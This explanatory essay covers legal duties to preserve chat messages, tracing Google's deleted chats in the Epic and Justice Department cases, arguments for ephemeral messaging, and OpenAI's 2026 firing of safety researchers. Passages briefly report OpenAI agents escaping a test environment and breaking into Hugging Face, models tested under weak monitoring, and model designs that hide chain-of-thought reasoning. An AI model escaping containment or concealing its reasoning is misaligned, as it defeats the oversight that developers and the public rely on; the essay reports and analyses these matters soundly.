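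A judge may impose the severe measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information in the litigation, which Allman (2024) calls "specific intent". The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment, meaning the party loses without a trial on the merits. The judge doesn't need separate proof of prejudice, because a party that deliberately destroyed evidence presumably expected it to help the other side.

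| What the judge finds | What Rule 37(e) allows |
|---|---|
| No duty yet, or reasonable steps, or a replacement for the lost information | Nothing |
| An unreasonable loss, without prejudice or intent | Nothing |
| An unreasonable loss that harmed the other side | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
| An unreasonable loss with intent to deprive the other side | An adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment |

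Suppose a company receives a legal complaint, and an administrator forgets to switch off the deletion setting on its chat tool. If important chats disappear, the jury may hear about the mistake. The judge can't tell jurors that they may assume the chats were damaging, because even allowing that assumption requires intent. If the administrator left the setting on because an executive wanted the plaintiffs to find nothing, every measure in the table becomes available, though the judge may still choose a mild one.

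The rule is therefore fairly lenient towards negligence. It also leaves open who must prove prejudice. This matters because the plaintiff usually can't say what the missing messages contained, and the company that lost them may not know either.

### Google's chats

Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Google on 13 August 2020, the day Google removed Fortnite from its Play app store. Epic claimed Google had illegally monopolised Android app distribution and in-app payments. Consumers, app developers and many state attorneys general brought similar cases, and the courts combined them before Judge Donato.

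Google's staff used the company's own chat software, which had a "history" setting. The US Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023), from a separate case about Google's search engine, describes how the setting worked. Google generally kept messages for 30 days to 18 months when history was on and deleted them after 24 hours when it was off. History was off by default in many chats, including every conversation between two people. If someone turned it on partway through a conversation, the software kept only the messages that followed.

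Google issued a litigation hold in September 2020 and sent four reminders. It automatically preserved the email of employees under the hold, who couldn't override this. But it left them to preserve their own chats, telling them not to use chat for subjects covered by the hold and to turn history on if a conversation strayed into one. Google could have turned history on for all of them centrally but chose not to. It also never checked whether they followed its instructions.

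Employees were poorly placed to make these choices. Donato gave the example of Jamie Rosenberg, a former vice president who worked on Google's platforms. Rosenberg had history off throughout his time at Google and had done nothing to preserve chats for the case. When a lawyer asked him whether Google's app distribution agreements with phone manufacturers were at issue, he said he wasn't familiar with the details. The plaintiffs considered those agreements a main subject of their claims.

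Tian Lim, who worked on Google Play, thought he could comply by putting the substance of a chat into another document. That would preserve only his account of the conversation. He never turned chat history on, and said he was under so many legal holds that it was impossible to think about whether each message needed saving.

Google also trained employees to "communicate with care". In one exercise, which the Justice Department reproduced in its motion, a colleague has drafted an angry late-night email about a product that has crashed 14 times. The recommended answer is to chat "off the record" instead of sending it. According to the training material, this is better than an email but still risky, because the other person could copy the chat. The exercise taught staff that Google didn't retain off-the-record chats as it did email, though it can also be read generously as innocent advice about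 office manners.

Employees' own messages were more damaging. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* collects many of them from the court papers. One employee wrote that "history is a liability". Another said the group kept chat history off so people could speak more freely. Margaret Lam, who worked on revenue-sharing agreements with phone manufacturers, asked colleagues several times to turn history off and once gave legal sensitivity as the reason. In another exchange, a colleague under several legal holds said they couldn't delete the chat, and the reply was "Ok maybe I take you off this convo".

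The plaintiffs also wrote in their brief that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing a substantive subject in a group chat, asked to turn its history off, and apparently tried to delete that request nine seconds later. When lawyers asked him about it under oath, he said he didn't recall.

These messages are good evidence that employees knew how the setting worked and that some used it to avoid leaving evidence. They don't show how common that was. The US Department of Justice noted in its later reply that the court had ordered Google to search its surviving chats, and deleted ones that remained temporarily in backups, for phrases including "off the record" and "history off". Such a search is bound to find the worst examples, and it can't find employees who never thought about the setting or who moved a sensitive conversation to a meeting room without writing about it.

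### Google's defence and Donato's findings

Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. It had produced a huge collection of contracts, emails, presentations and strategy papers, and asked why the chats would contain anything those didn't. Its head of information governance, Genaro Lopez, testified that employees typically used chat for quick questions or personal subjects such as birth announcements. He said the 24-hour period was meant to protect privacy and security, reduce storage costs and help people work efficiently.

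Those are ordinary reasons for a short retention period, and they would probably have been enough if nobody had sued. They are much weaker reasons to keep deleting 360 people's messages after a suit had begun. Lopez didn't know of any study of what saving chats would cost, even for this case. Google had already decided that it could preserve the same people's email without their help.

Donato ruled on 28 March 2023, after a two-day evidentiary hearing. He found that employees routinely discussed substantive business in chat, including matters relevant to the lawsuit. He concluded that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats and that the plaintiffs couldn't recover or replace the deleted ones. He also found that Google had intended to subvert discovery, the process in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. That finding made the severe measures under Rule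 37(e) available.

Google's lack of candour counted heavily against it. In October 2020 it assured the court that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence, but did not mention chats. It did not tell the plaintiffs about the 24-hour deletion until 21 October 2021, many months after they had first asked. It later claimed that it could not change the default for individual custodians, which Donato found "was not truthful". A company that disclosed its chat settings in the first month and asked the judge whether they were acceptable would be in a far better position, even if it had deleted as many messages by then.

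Google had a somewhat better argument on prejudice. The parties had agreed that it would search for documents from after the suit began for only 21 of 44 custodians, so it argued that few of the lost chats would have reached the plaintiffs. Donato refused to let Google rely on that agreement, because the plaintiffs had made it without knowing about the deletion. His refusal was fair to the plaintiffs, but it didn't establish how many useful messages were missing.

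In February 2023, almost 30 months into the suit, Google told the court that it would turn chat history on for all employees then under the litigation hold (383 by one count) and prevent them from turning it off. The threat of sanctions seems to have prompted this change after the duty to preserve messages had failed to do so.

### The Epic trial

Donato had already refused to end the case in the plaintiffs' favour over the chats. In March 2023 he ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable legal costs for the dispute over them, and put off deciding on a further penalty until he could see what other evidence the plaintiffs had. Epic then asked him to instruct the jury that it *may* infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. Google called the instruction severe and the claim that the chats would have helped Epic "rank speculation". Donato approved the instruction.

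At the trial, which began in November 2023, Pichai testified that he had sometimes marked emails as legally privileged only to show that they were confidential. (Privilege protects genuine requests for legal advice from disclosure.) Emily Garber, a Google lawyer, described employees who added a lawyer to an email because they believed this would make it privileged, and called the practice "fake privilege". Lam testified that she had "no idea" which chats were relevant, though Google had left that decision to her.

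Donato considered whether to *require* the jury to make the inference. He held a hearing without the jury, where the main witness was Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer. Donato wrote in his *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) that Walker knew little about the problems and hadn't investigated them. He added that requiring the inference would have been well within his discretion, but he left the choice to the jury. He also barred Epic from arguing about Google's conduct before August 2020.

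The nine jurors found unanimously for Epic in December 2023, after 15 days of trial. Nobody outside the jury knows whether they drew the inference. They could have reached the same verdict without it, because they had heard 45 witnesses and seen more than 300 documents, some of which discussed ways to stop phone manufacturers from installing rival app stores. Google asked for a new trial partly because of the instruction, and Donato refused in July 2024.

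The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict and the resulting injunction in July 2025 and declined to rehear the case in September. The appeal mainly concerned other questions, such as how to define the markets and whether Google should have faced a jury, so it offers limited guidance on how far a judge can go in responding to missing chats.

During the trial, Donato called this the "most serious and disturbing evidence" of intentional suppression he had seen in a decade as a judge. According to Edelman, Donato said he would independently investigate who at Google was responsible for tolerating it. His July 2024 order describes the hearing with Walker but reports no findings from any wider inquiry and doesn't name a person responsible for the chat policy. The known consequences, the legal costs and the jury instruction, fell on the company.

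### Why two other judges imposed no sanctions

The Justice Department and a group of states were also suing Google in Washington, over its search business. In February 2023 they asked for sanctions over the same 24-hour deletion. Unlike Epic, they had a written statement from November 2019 in which Google told the department that its legal hold "suspends auto-deletion". History-off chats were still being deleted until February 2023.

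The Justice Department argued that Google had foreseen the case by the middle of 2019, before the government sued in October 2020. Google had claimed legal protection for certain documents from as early as May 2019, refusing to hand them over because they concerned a Justice Department investigation. The department argued that if Google knew enough to make that claim, it should also have known to stop deleting chats.

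Judge Amit Mehta initially said he couldn't tell whether Google had acted with intent, or even whether its steps had been unreasonable. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* reports that Mehta ordered Google to give him its hold notices and statements from 20 custodians about their use of chat. On 5 August 2024, he found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies but imposed no sanctions for the chats. He devoted three of the opinion's 286 pages to the issue, according to BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024).

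The ABA Journal explained that Mehta did not need to presume anything about the deleted messages to find Google liable. He wrote that the requested sanctions "do not move the needle". He said he wasn't condoning the deletion, and warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril".

Judge Leonie Brinkema took much the same approach in Virginia, where the Justice Department had sued over Google's advertising technology. Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) noted that the parties were due to argue about destroyed evidence before that trial. In April 2025 Brinkema held Google liable in two advertising markets. She wrote that its handling of chats and privilege might well deserve sanctions, but she didn't need an adverse inference because the testimony and surviving documents had proved the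 case.

| Case | Who decided liability | Result for Google | Sanction over chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic (Google Play) | Jury | Liable | Legal costs; jury allowed to draw an adverse inference |
| United States (search) | Judge Mehta | Liable | None |
| United States (advertising technology) | Judge Brinkema | Liable | None |

Donato had a jury, which probably explains much of the difference. He had to tell nine jurors what they could infer from the missing evidence, while Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves and could find for the government on the documents they had. A judge deciding the facts also has a practical reason to leave out an unnecessary inference, since the losing party may attack it on appeal. Aldo Badini, a lawyer at Winston & Strawn, made this point about Mehta in the firm's *Aldo Badini Discusses Google Antitrust Ruling with Law360*. He also noted that the department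 wanted the missing chats to count as evidence that Google intended to keep its monopoly, but the department didn't have to prove intent.

Mehta's reasoning is sensible when the plaintiff can win anyway, but it is weaker as a deterrent. He was "taken aback" by Google's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail, and thought they explained why the case lacked the blatant emails found in older monopoly cases. He therefore believed that Google had succeeded in weakening the record, yet he did not penalize it, and Google lost only what it spent arguing the issue.

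Google also lost on liability in all three cases, so none of them shows what happens when the surviving evidence is too weak to prove the claim. An adverse inference would matter most in such a case, but it would also be hardest to justify, because the judge would have little other evidence of what the missing messages contained. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* summarises a January 2025 motion in which Texas and other states asked another court for sanctions over Google's chats.

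### Default judgment and the agencies' warning

Courts sometimes impose much harsher penalties than Donato did. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a self-driving car company accused former executives of taking its trade secrets to a rival called AllRide. AllRide left a 90-day deletion setting running on its email after the suit began. Its staff also started using a messaging app with disappearing messages after the judge had ordered the company to preserve evidence, and it wiped accounts and computers. In April 2020 Judge Edward Davila imposed terminating sanctions, so AllRide lost its chance to contest the claims at trial. The case is extreme because AllRide directly violated a court order. A company that merely kept its old chat settings for too long would probably not face the same sanctions.

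In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division announced new wording for their preservation letters and for several kinds of formal demand for documents. To remove doubt about whether chats are covered, the new wording expressly includes workplace collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging. A company that receives one of these letters will struggle to claim later that it hadn't thought of its disappearing messages, which makes intent easier to prove.

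The agencies presented the wording as clarifying duties that companies already had, so the duty to preserve doesn't depend on whether officials keep using it. But the letters go only to companies that an agency is already investigating or whose merger it is reviewing, so they can't protect records that were lost before the agency became interested.

### Applying the duty to deployment decisions

A spoliation motion against xAI is already testing this duty on AI developers. The duty reasonably fits a company that has received a complaint about a model it released, because the company knows roughly what the dispute is about, can identify the people who approved the release, and can turn off their deletion timers the same day. After the Google rulings, it would be reckless for the company to rely on those people to turn off the timers themselves.

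The duty to preserve messages is hard to apply to deployment decisions because executives usually make them before anyone has a complaint. After a failed safety test, a company may suspect that its model could hurt someone but still not know who might sue or over what. Knowing that advanced AI attracts lawsuits is probably not enough to trigger the duty either, because the duty would then cover every message at every developer all the time. A company may have a clearer warning if, for example, a customer has threatened to sue over an earlier version with the same fault.

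An executive who writes "we will get sued if we ship this" makes it easier for an opponent to argue that the duty to preserve messages had begun. The executive could avoid that by saying it aloud. Rule 37(e) applies to electronic information that a party had and lost, so it gives a court no remedy for an unrecorded remark. One Google witness in the Epic trial had answered a colleague's question about a contract's competition risks by suggesting that they discuss it in person instead of in writing.

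A hold also can't save messages that have already expired, as in the invented case. If a company with Google's 24-hour setting first foresees a lawsuit four months after a release, even a perfect hold will preserve none of the chats in which staff argued about the release.

The same thing happened, legally, to Google's older chats. Google pointed out that most of the conduct Epic complained about predated the suit, often by years, so its ordinary deletion policy would have removed those conversations before any duty to preserve them arose. Donato's limit on Epic's closing argument is consistent with this. Even in the case where a judge treated Google most harshly, the adverse inference didn't cover the period in which Google made many of the deals that the jury found illegal.

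A company that can set its own retention period can decide how much of its past an opponent in a lawsuit will be able to see. Defenders of that freedom can reply that the company chooses without knowing which disputes will arise, and that short periods have legitimate uses. Both points are true of most companies, but they are less persuasive for a developer that knows it will make high-risk deployment decisions every few months.

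It can also be unclear whether a company has to preserve messages on employees' personal phones. A party has to preserve what is in its "control", and courts often look at whether the party has a legal right to obtain the material. If two executives discuss a release over Signal on their own phones, the company's employment policies may or may not give it that right.

The duty is also owed in litigation, not to a supervisor. Suppose a regulator wants to know why a developer weakened a filter, and nobody has been hurt. An investigation can make a lawsuit foreseeable, as the Justice Department argued in the search case, but only a judge in a lawsuit can impose the remedies in Rule 37(e). A board member or an embedded evaluator who finds the messages missing can't ask for those remedies.

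An adverse inference, even when a court imposes one, compensates the other side without recovering the facts. The Epic jury could assume that the lost chats were bad for Google, but it couldn't learn what was in them. Such an assumption is often enough to decide who should win, but it is little help to someone trying to find out whether executives understood a test result or how to prevent the next mistake.

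A statute that required developers to keep certain records from the start would make Rule 37(e) more useful, but the drafting committee warned that breaking a separate record-keeping duty doesn't by itself prove a failure to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit. The *Judicature* article gives two ways the breach could still help a plaintiff. If the company knew about the duty and normally obeyed it, a sudden gap in its records may suggest intent. And if the law exists to protect people like the plaintiff, a judge may conclude that the company should have foreseen a lawsuit from them when it failed to keep the records.

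## The case for letting some conversations disappear

Courts gave little weight to Google's privacy and security reasons for deleting chats once Epic had sued. But many organisations use ephemeral messaging when no lawsuit is pending or expected, and their case for it is stronger than the Google rulings might suggest.

*Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021), written by lawyers at The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit research institute, presents much of the case for letting some conversations disappear. It defines ephemeral messaging more narrowly than usual. The app must automatically delete messages for both sender and recipient and use end-to-end encryption, so that even the company running the app can't read them. A workplace chat tool with a 90-day timer usually wouldn't qualify because it lacks that encryption. The distinction between deletion and encryption matters because some of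 the security benefits come from encryption, which a company can use without deleting anything.

### Less for a thief to find

Nobody can steal a message that no longer exists. The Sedona Conference considers holding less data one of the most effective ways to secure it, particularly for organisations that are launching a product or handling valuable intellectual property, and frontier developers do both. Some of their messages would also be dangerous if stolen, such as a chat in which an evaluator explains how to get past a safeguard.

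How much automatic deletion helps depends on the kind of theft. Suppose again that a firm's staff send a million messages a year, all stored on one server. A thief who copies the server once gets only the messages that haven't yet been deleted, but an intruder who stays for a year could copy each new message before the timer deletes it.

| Retention period | Messages lost in a single theft | Messages lost to an intruder who stays a year |
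|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 million | 4 million |
| 90 days | About 250,000 | About 1.25 million |
| 7 days | About 19,000 | About 1.02 million |

Cutting the retention period from three years to 90 days reduces the messages exposed in a single theft by a factor of about 12, but those exposed in a long intrusion by a factor of only about three. A foreign intelligence service would probably prefer the long intrusion. The firm could get some of the benefit without deleting anything, by moving old messages into an encrypted archive that very few people can open. Someone who stole one engineer's password would then find only recent chats, although the archive would itself be an attractive target.

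Security teams also need somewhere to talk when they can't trust the company's systems. An intruder who can read staff email can follow the effort to remove them, so incident responders have long used a separate channel. An AI developer might need one because of its own models. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and staff handling such an escape have good reason not to discuss their plans anywhere the agents might read them. But the team could still save a copy of the conversation once the danger had passed.

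Talking in person isn't always safer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room.

### Personal data and the cost of archives

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data deleted, with some exceptions. The law applies to many companies outside Europe, including those that offer services to people there, and fines can go up to €20 million or 4 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Workplace chats contain a lot of personal data, such as who is ill and which job applicant interviewed badly. A company that deletes them automatically has less to search when somebody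 asks for their data, and less to report if it suffers a breach.

The Sedona Conference cites the €14.5 million fine that Berlin's data protection commissioner imposed on the property company Deutsche Wohnen in 2019 for keeping private data for years. Litigation over the fine later reached the EU's Court of Justice. Because the case was about tenants' records, it is little help in deciding whether a company may keep its executives' messages about a product launch.

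The GDPR lets an organisation keep data it needs for a legitimate purpose, which could plausibly include explaining why it released a risky model. It also has a provision for data that an organisation must process to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or member-state law. An American developer that kept messages to satisfy a Californian statute would therefore need another justification, probably its legitimate interests. Data protection law is a good reason to set an end date for every archive and leave out birthday messages, but it does little to justify deleting an argument about a failed safety test after seven days.

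The argument from cost has a similar limit. Sorting old material is expensive because the people who understood it may have left, and deleting routine messages automatically avoids that work. But the savings come mostly from deleting the huge volume of meeting requests and duplicate threads. A developer could let those expire and still keep the messages of the relatively few people involved in deployment decisions.

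### The conditions lawyers attach

The Sedona Conference wants judges and regulators to stop assuming that a company that uses disappearing messages has something to hide. The US Department of Justice had already moved in that direction. In 2017 it expected companies seeking full credit for remediation in foreign bribery cases to prohibit software that didn't retain business messages. By 2019 it asked instead for "appropriate guidance and controls" on such software.

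The commentary recommends that a company do several things before it relies on ephemeral messaging:

- write a policy that explains what the app is for, what could go wrong and how the company will manage the risks;
- choose an app with adjustable retention periods and a way to suspend deletion for a litigation hold, or be ready to stop using the app when a hold begins;
- consider forbidding staff from picking consumer apps for one-off business purposes;
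- train staff and periodically check whether they follow the policy.

The policy might allow disappearing messages only for scheduling, or also for incident response and confidential cross-border investigations. A court could then treat the company's use of them as reasonable and in good faith, unless the circumstances suggested otherwise. If important custodians started or kept using disappearing messages after the duty to preserve began, the court might infer that they meant to hide something. The commentary also accepts that companies in highly regulated industries may find that the risks outweigh the benefits.

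Two executives who discuss a release on Signal and set their own timer for deleting the messages would probably fail this test. If the company hasn't approved Signal, it has no policy on its use and can't suspend the timer or check what the executives do.

The commentary's boldest suggestion is that it may be right to treat an ephemeral message like a phone call instead of an email. Companies generally don't have to record their phone calls, and it can seem arbitrary to require a record just because two people typed. But the commentary also gives reasons to resist the comparison. People can exchange far more by message than by phone, and they can attach documents. The app may also delete the evidence that they communicated, while a phone company's records will often at least show an investigator that a call took place.

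### Whether a permanent record makes people less frank

The most important argument for ephemeral messaging in deployment decisions is that retention rules meant to preserve objections can discourage people from raising them. An engineer who notices an odd test result that is probably nothing may not mention it if the message will be kept for years, for fear that a lawyer will one day read it aloud without the word "probably".

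The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the US Federal Reserve group that sets interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings for years to help them write the minutes, and most members didn't know that verbatim transcripts survived. The members found out in autumn 1993, and under pressure from Congress the committee agreed to publish the transcripts after a delay of about five years. Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, had told the House Banking Committee that the debate depended heavily on members being free to test new ideas and reject many of them.

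Economists could therefore compare how members spoke before and after they knew that the public would eventually read their words. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, started with a model of committee members who worry about their careers. In the model, a member who dissents in private and turns out to be wrong loses little, but the same mistake in public could damage their reputation, so members have more reason to go along with the chairman when debate is public. To test this, they built a dataset from the committee's deliberations and found that members became less willing to voice dissent after the change. What members said is a better measure than how they voted, because a member can argue against a proposal and still vote for it.

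A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 has a weakness. Other things changed too, including the economy and the membership, and in February 1994 the Fed began to announce its rate decisions straight away. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with this in a 2018 article by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more of a reputation still to make, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy should affect everyone. The estimate is:

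(newer members after − newer members before) − (experienced members after − experienced members before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that newer members went from asking ten questions per meeting to six, while experienced members went from ten to nine. The estimated effect of publication would be (6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3, or three fewer questions per meeting.

The three economists used software to identify the topics in each member's statements, and they found both good and bad effects. When newer members discussed the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests they prepared better. When the committee debated interest rates, the newer members spoke less often and kept closer to the chairman's topics. The economists also measured each speaker's influence by whether other members later took up the subjects that speaker had raised. On that measure, the benefit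 of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

Publication may also have moved some of the missing dissent to informal meetings, where it wasn't transcribed. Other economists have modelled a committee whose members want to hide their disagreements from the public. In their model, once the committee has to publish transcripts, members settle their differences at an informal meeting beforehand, and the official meeting becomes more harmonious. The Fed's voting and discussion data fit that account.

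These findings only partly support the engineer's worry. The Fed published its transcripts under members' names, while a company's archive would normally stay closed unless a regulator, a court or the company itself had a reason to open it. Central bankers also have public reputations that most engineers don't. But an engineer's boss might be able to read the archive the next day, which could be more intimidating than publication five years later. Neither study measured whether the committee set interest rates any better or worse.

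The tapes had been running all along, but the expected readers of the transcripts changed in 1993. A company worried about candour could therefore restrict who can open its archive, and for what reason, before it considers deleting anything.

### A Signal group under federal record laws

Government officials have used disappearing messages even when the law required them to keep records. In March 2025, senior members of the Trump administration discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, had mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the group. Goldberg reported that Waltz had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four.

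Under US federal records law, an official who does government business through an unofficial messaging account must copy the message to an official account when sending it, or forward it there within 20 days. If the app is set to delete messages after a week, the message disappears 13 days before that deadline unless someone saves it first.

The watchdog group American Oversight sued the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and other officials the day after Goldberg's story appeared. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, Judge James Boasberg promptly ordered the agencies to preserve the messages from 11 to 15 March. A CIA official later told the court that the copy on the CIA director's account no longer contained any of the substantive discussion. In June, Boasberg ordered steps to protect messages that still existed, but he didn't think the court could do anything about those already deleted.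 The Pentagon's inspector general also investigated, and had to rely largely on the version published in *The Atlantic*.

Security was a weak argument for the officials' use of Signal. The encryption worked, but it couldn't stop one of them from inviting a journalist. A government system limited to cleared staff probably would have prevented that. The public has a record of the discussion because of that mistake, much as the CFTC learned about JPMorgan's WhatsApp messages from a third party.

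### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a 2025 paper, the three and their co-authors had argued that developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The fullest account of the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

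That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

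Korbak knew Greenblatt through a different project. OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carry out a limited investigation. OpenAI put Korbak on the team working with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

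On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Later that month its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times reports that the staff saw on some of those phones that disappearing messages were turned on for chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, which fits OpenAI's statement of 9 October that they happened the previous week.

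OpenAI has consistently said that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. In its first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it accused them of doing so "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, it called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter the day before. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI hasn't publicly specified what information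 they mishandled.

All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had allegedly mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

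Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages as a reason for firing them, but Wang says the company told her it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Some headlines oversimplified this by saying that OpenAI fired all three over Signal chats. Wang says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the email almost a year earlier, and had then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its case against Wang even harder to understand.

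Outsiders can't tell which side is right. thezvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who commented believed the researchers, but few of them could have seen the evidence. OpenAI has seen more and released very little. It may have good reasons, since publishing the details could expose the secrets it was trying to protect. If the messages with Greenblatt had survived, they might have settled part of the dispute. If Balesni did remove the company's secrets before sharing his proposal, the thread could have helped him prove it.

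The open letter of 8 October urged OpenAI to keep its promise to host independent auditors. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the researchers feared the company would use their dismissals to justify ending that work. OpenAI did sign agreements with four outside assessors in November, but the dismissals may still have made the audits less effective. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell the auditors what is going on. Korbak says he has heard the same from people still at OpenAI. Both have an interest in saying so, but it would not be surprising if their colleagues had become more careful.

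Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence, and requested answers by 13 November. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information.

In the same letter, the lawmakers cite a *New York Times* report that two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI left this out of its 31 August reply to a previous letter from Casar. A complete decision record would have to include an exchange like this.

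### How one ban can serve two purposes

If a company bans all unrecorded channels, its managers decide whose phones to check. The company could use the ban to discipline two executives who approved a risky release over Signal, but also an employee who contacted an outside expert because those executives weren't listening.

This is a bigger problem if nearly everybody breaks the rule. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If that was also true inside OpenAI, the company could have found violations on many phones, and which phones it chose to inspect would matter more than what it found. The law firm Freshfields, summarising a later Sedona Conference commentary on mobile devices, notes that courts increasingly check whether a company's practice matches its policy. Employees could fairly ask whether it does, too. A ban is more credible if the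 company supplies an approved alternative and inspects executives' phones on the same terms as everybody else's.

OpenAI still had a legitimate problem, because the design of a leading model is extremely valuable and a company can't easily trace a leak through conversations that delete themselves. Anthropic also sets limits, even though it gives METR's staff what it calls "employee-like access". According to Hindustan Times, its employees should share information with METR, except about model architectures and certain other subjects. With a written limit like that, a researcher in Korbak's position would know in advance which conversations were allowed. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff deal with auditors.

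Moving all off-channel conversations onto company Slack would solve the leak problem but make assessors' work harder. An assessor checking whether managers ignored a warning needs employees to speak honestly about those managers, and employees are less likely to do that if the company can read the conversation the same day. Disappearing messages give employees privacy but leave no evidence if the company later disputes what they said. If the assessor kept a record that the company couldn't open on its own authority, employees would have more privacy than on Slack, and the evidence would be preserved.

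OpenAI has itself objected to an employer accessing former employees' personal devices and accounts. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that OpenAI accuses Apple of encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then continuing to access them after the employees leave. OpenAI's own conduct was different because it asked current employees to unlock their phones during an investigation. But both disputes show how hard it is to separate an employer's records from an employee's private life when both are on the same device.

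### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws generally protect employees based on what they disclosed and to whom. Two California laws are the most relevant to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in general, provided they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026 and covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

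| Who receives the information | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general or a federal authority | Covered | Covered |
| The employee's manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Covered | Covered, if the colleague is also a safety employee |
| An outside safety researcher or nonprofit | Not listed | Not listed |
| A journalist | Not listed | Not listed |

Neither law would therefore clearly protect an employee for a Signal conversation with Greenblatt, however serious the subject. An employee who raises concerns inside the company may have a stronger claim. Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, who may well count as having authority over him. He would still have to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a specific danger, and a general argument that the industry should avoid opaque designs might not be enough.

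Under SB 53, if a safety employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. A strict ban on disappearing messages could make this much easier to show, because the company could point to a real violation unrelated to safety. The employee's best answer would be evidence that colleagues broke the same rule and kept their jobs.

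SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer from adopting a policy that prevents these employees from making protected disclosures. It seems, then, that a company couldn't enforce a ban on Signal against a safety employee who used the app to contact the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. Capturing every message along with its sender's name could destroy that anonymity, so a retention rule would need an exemption for protected disclosures.

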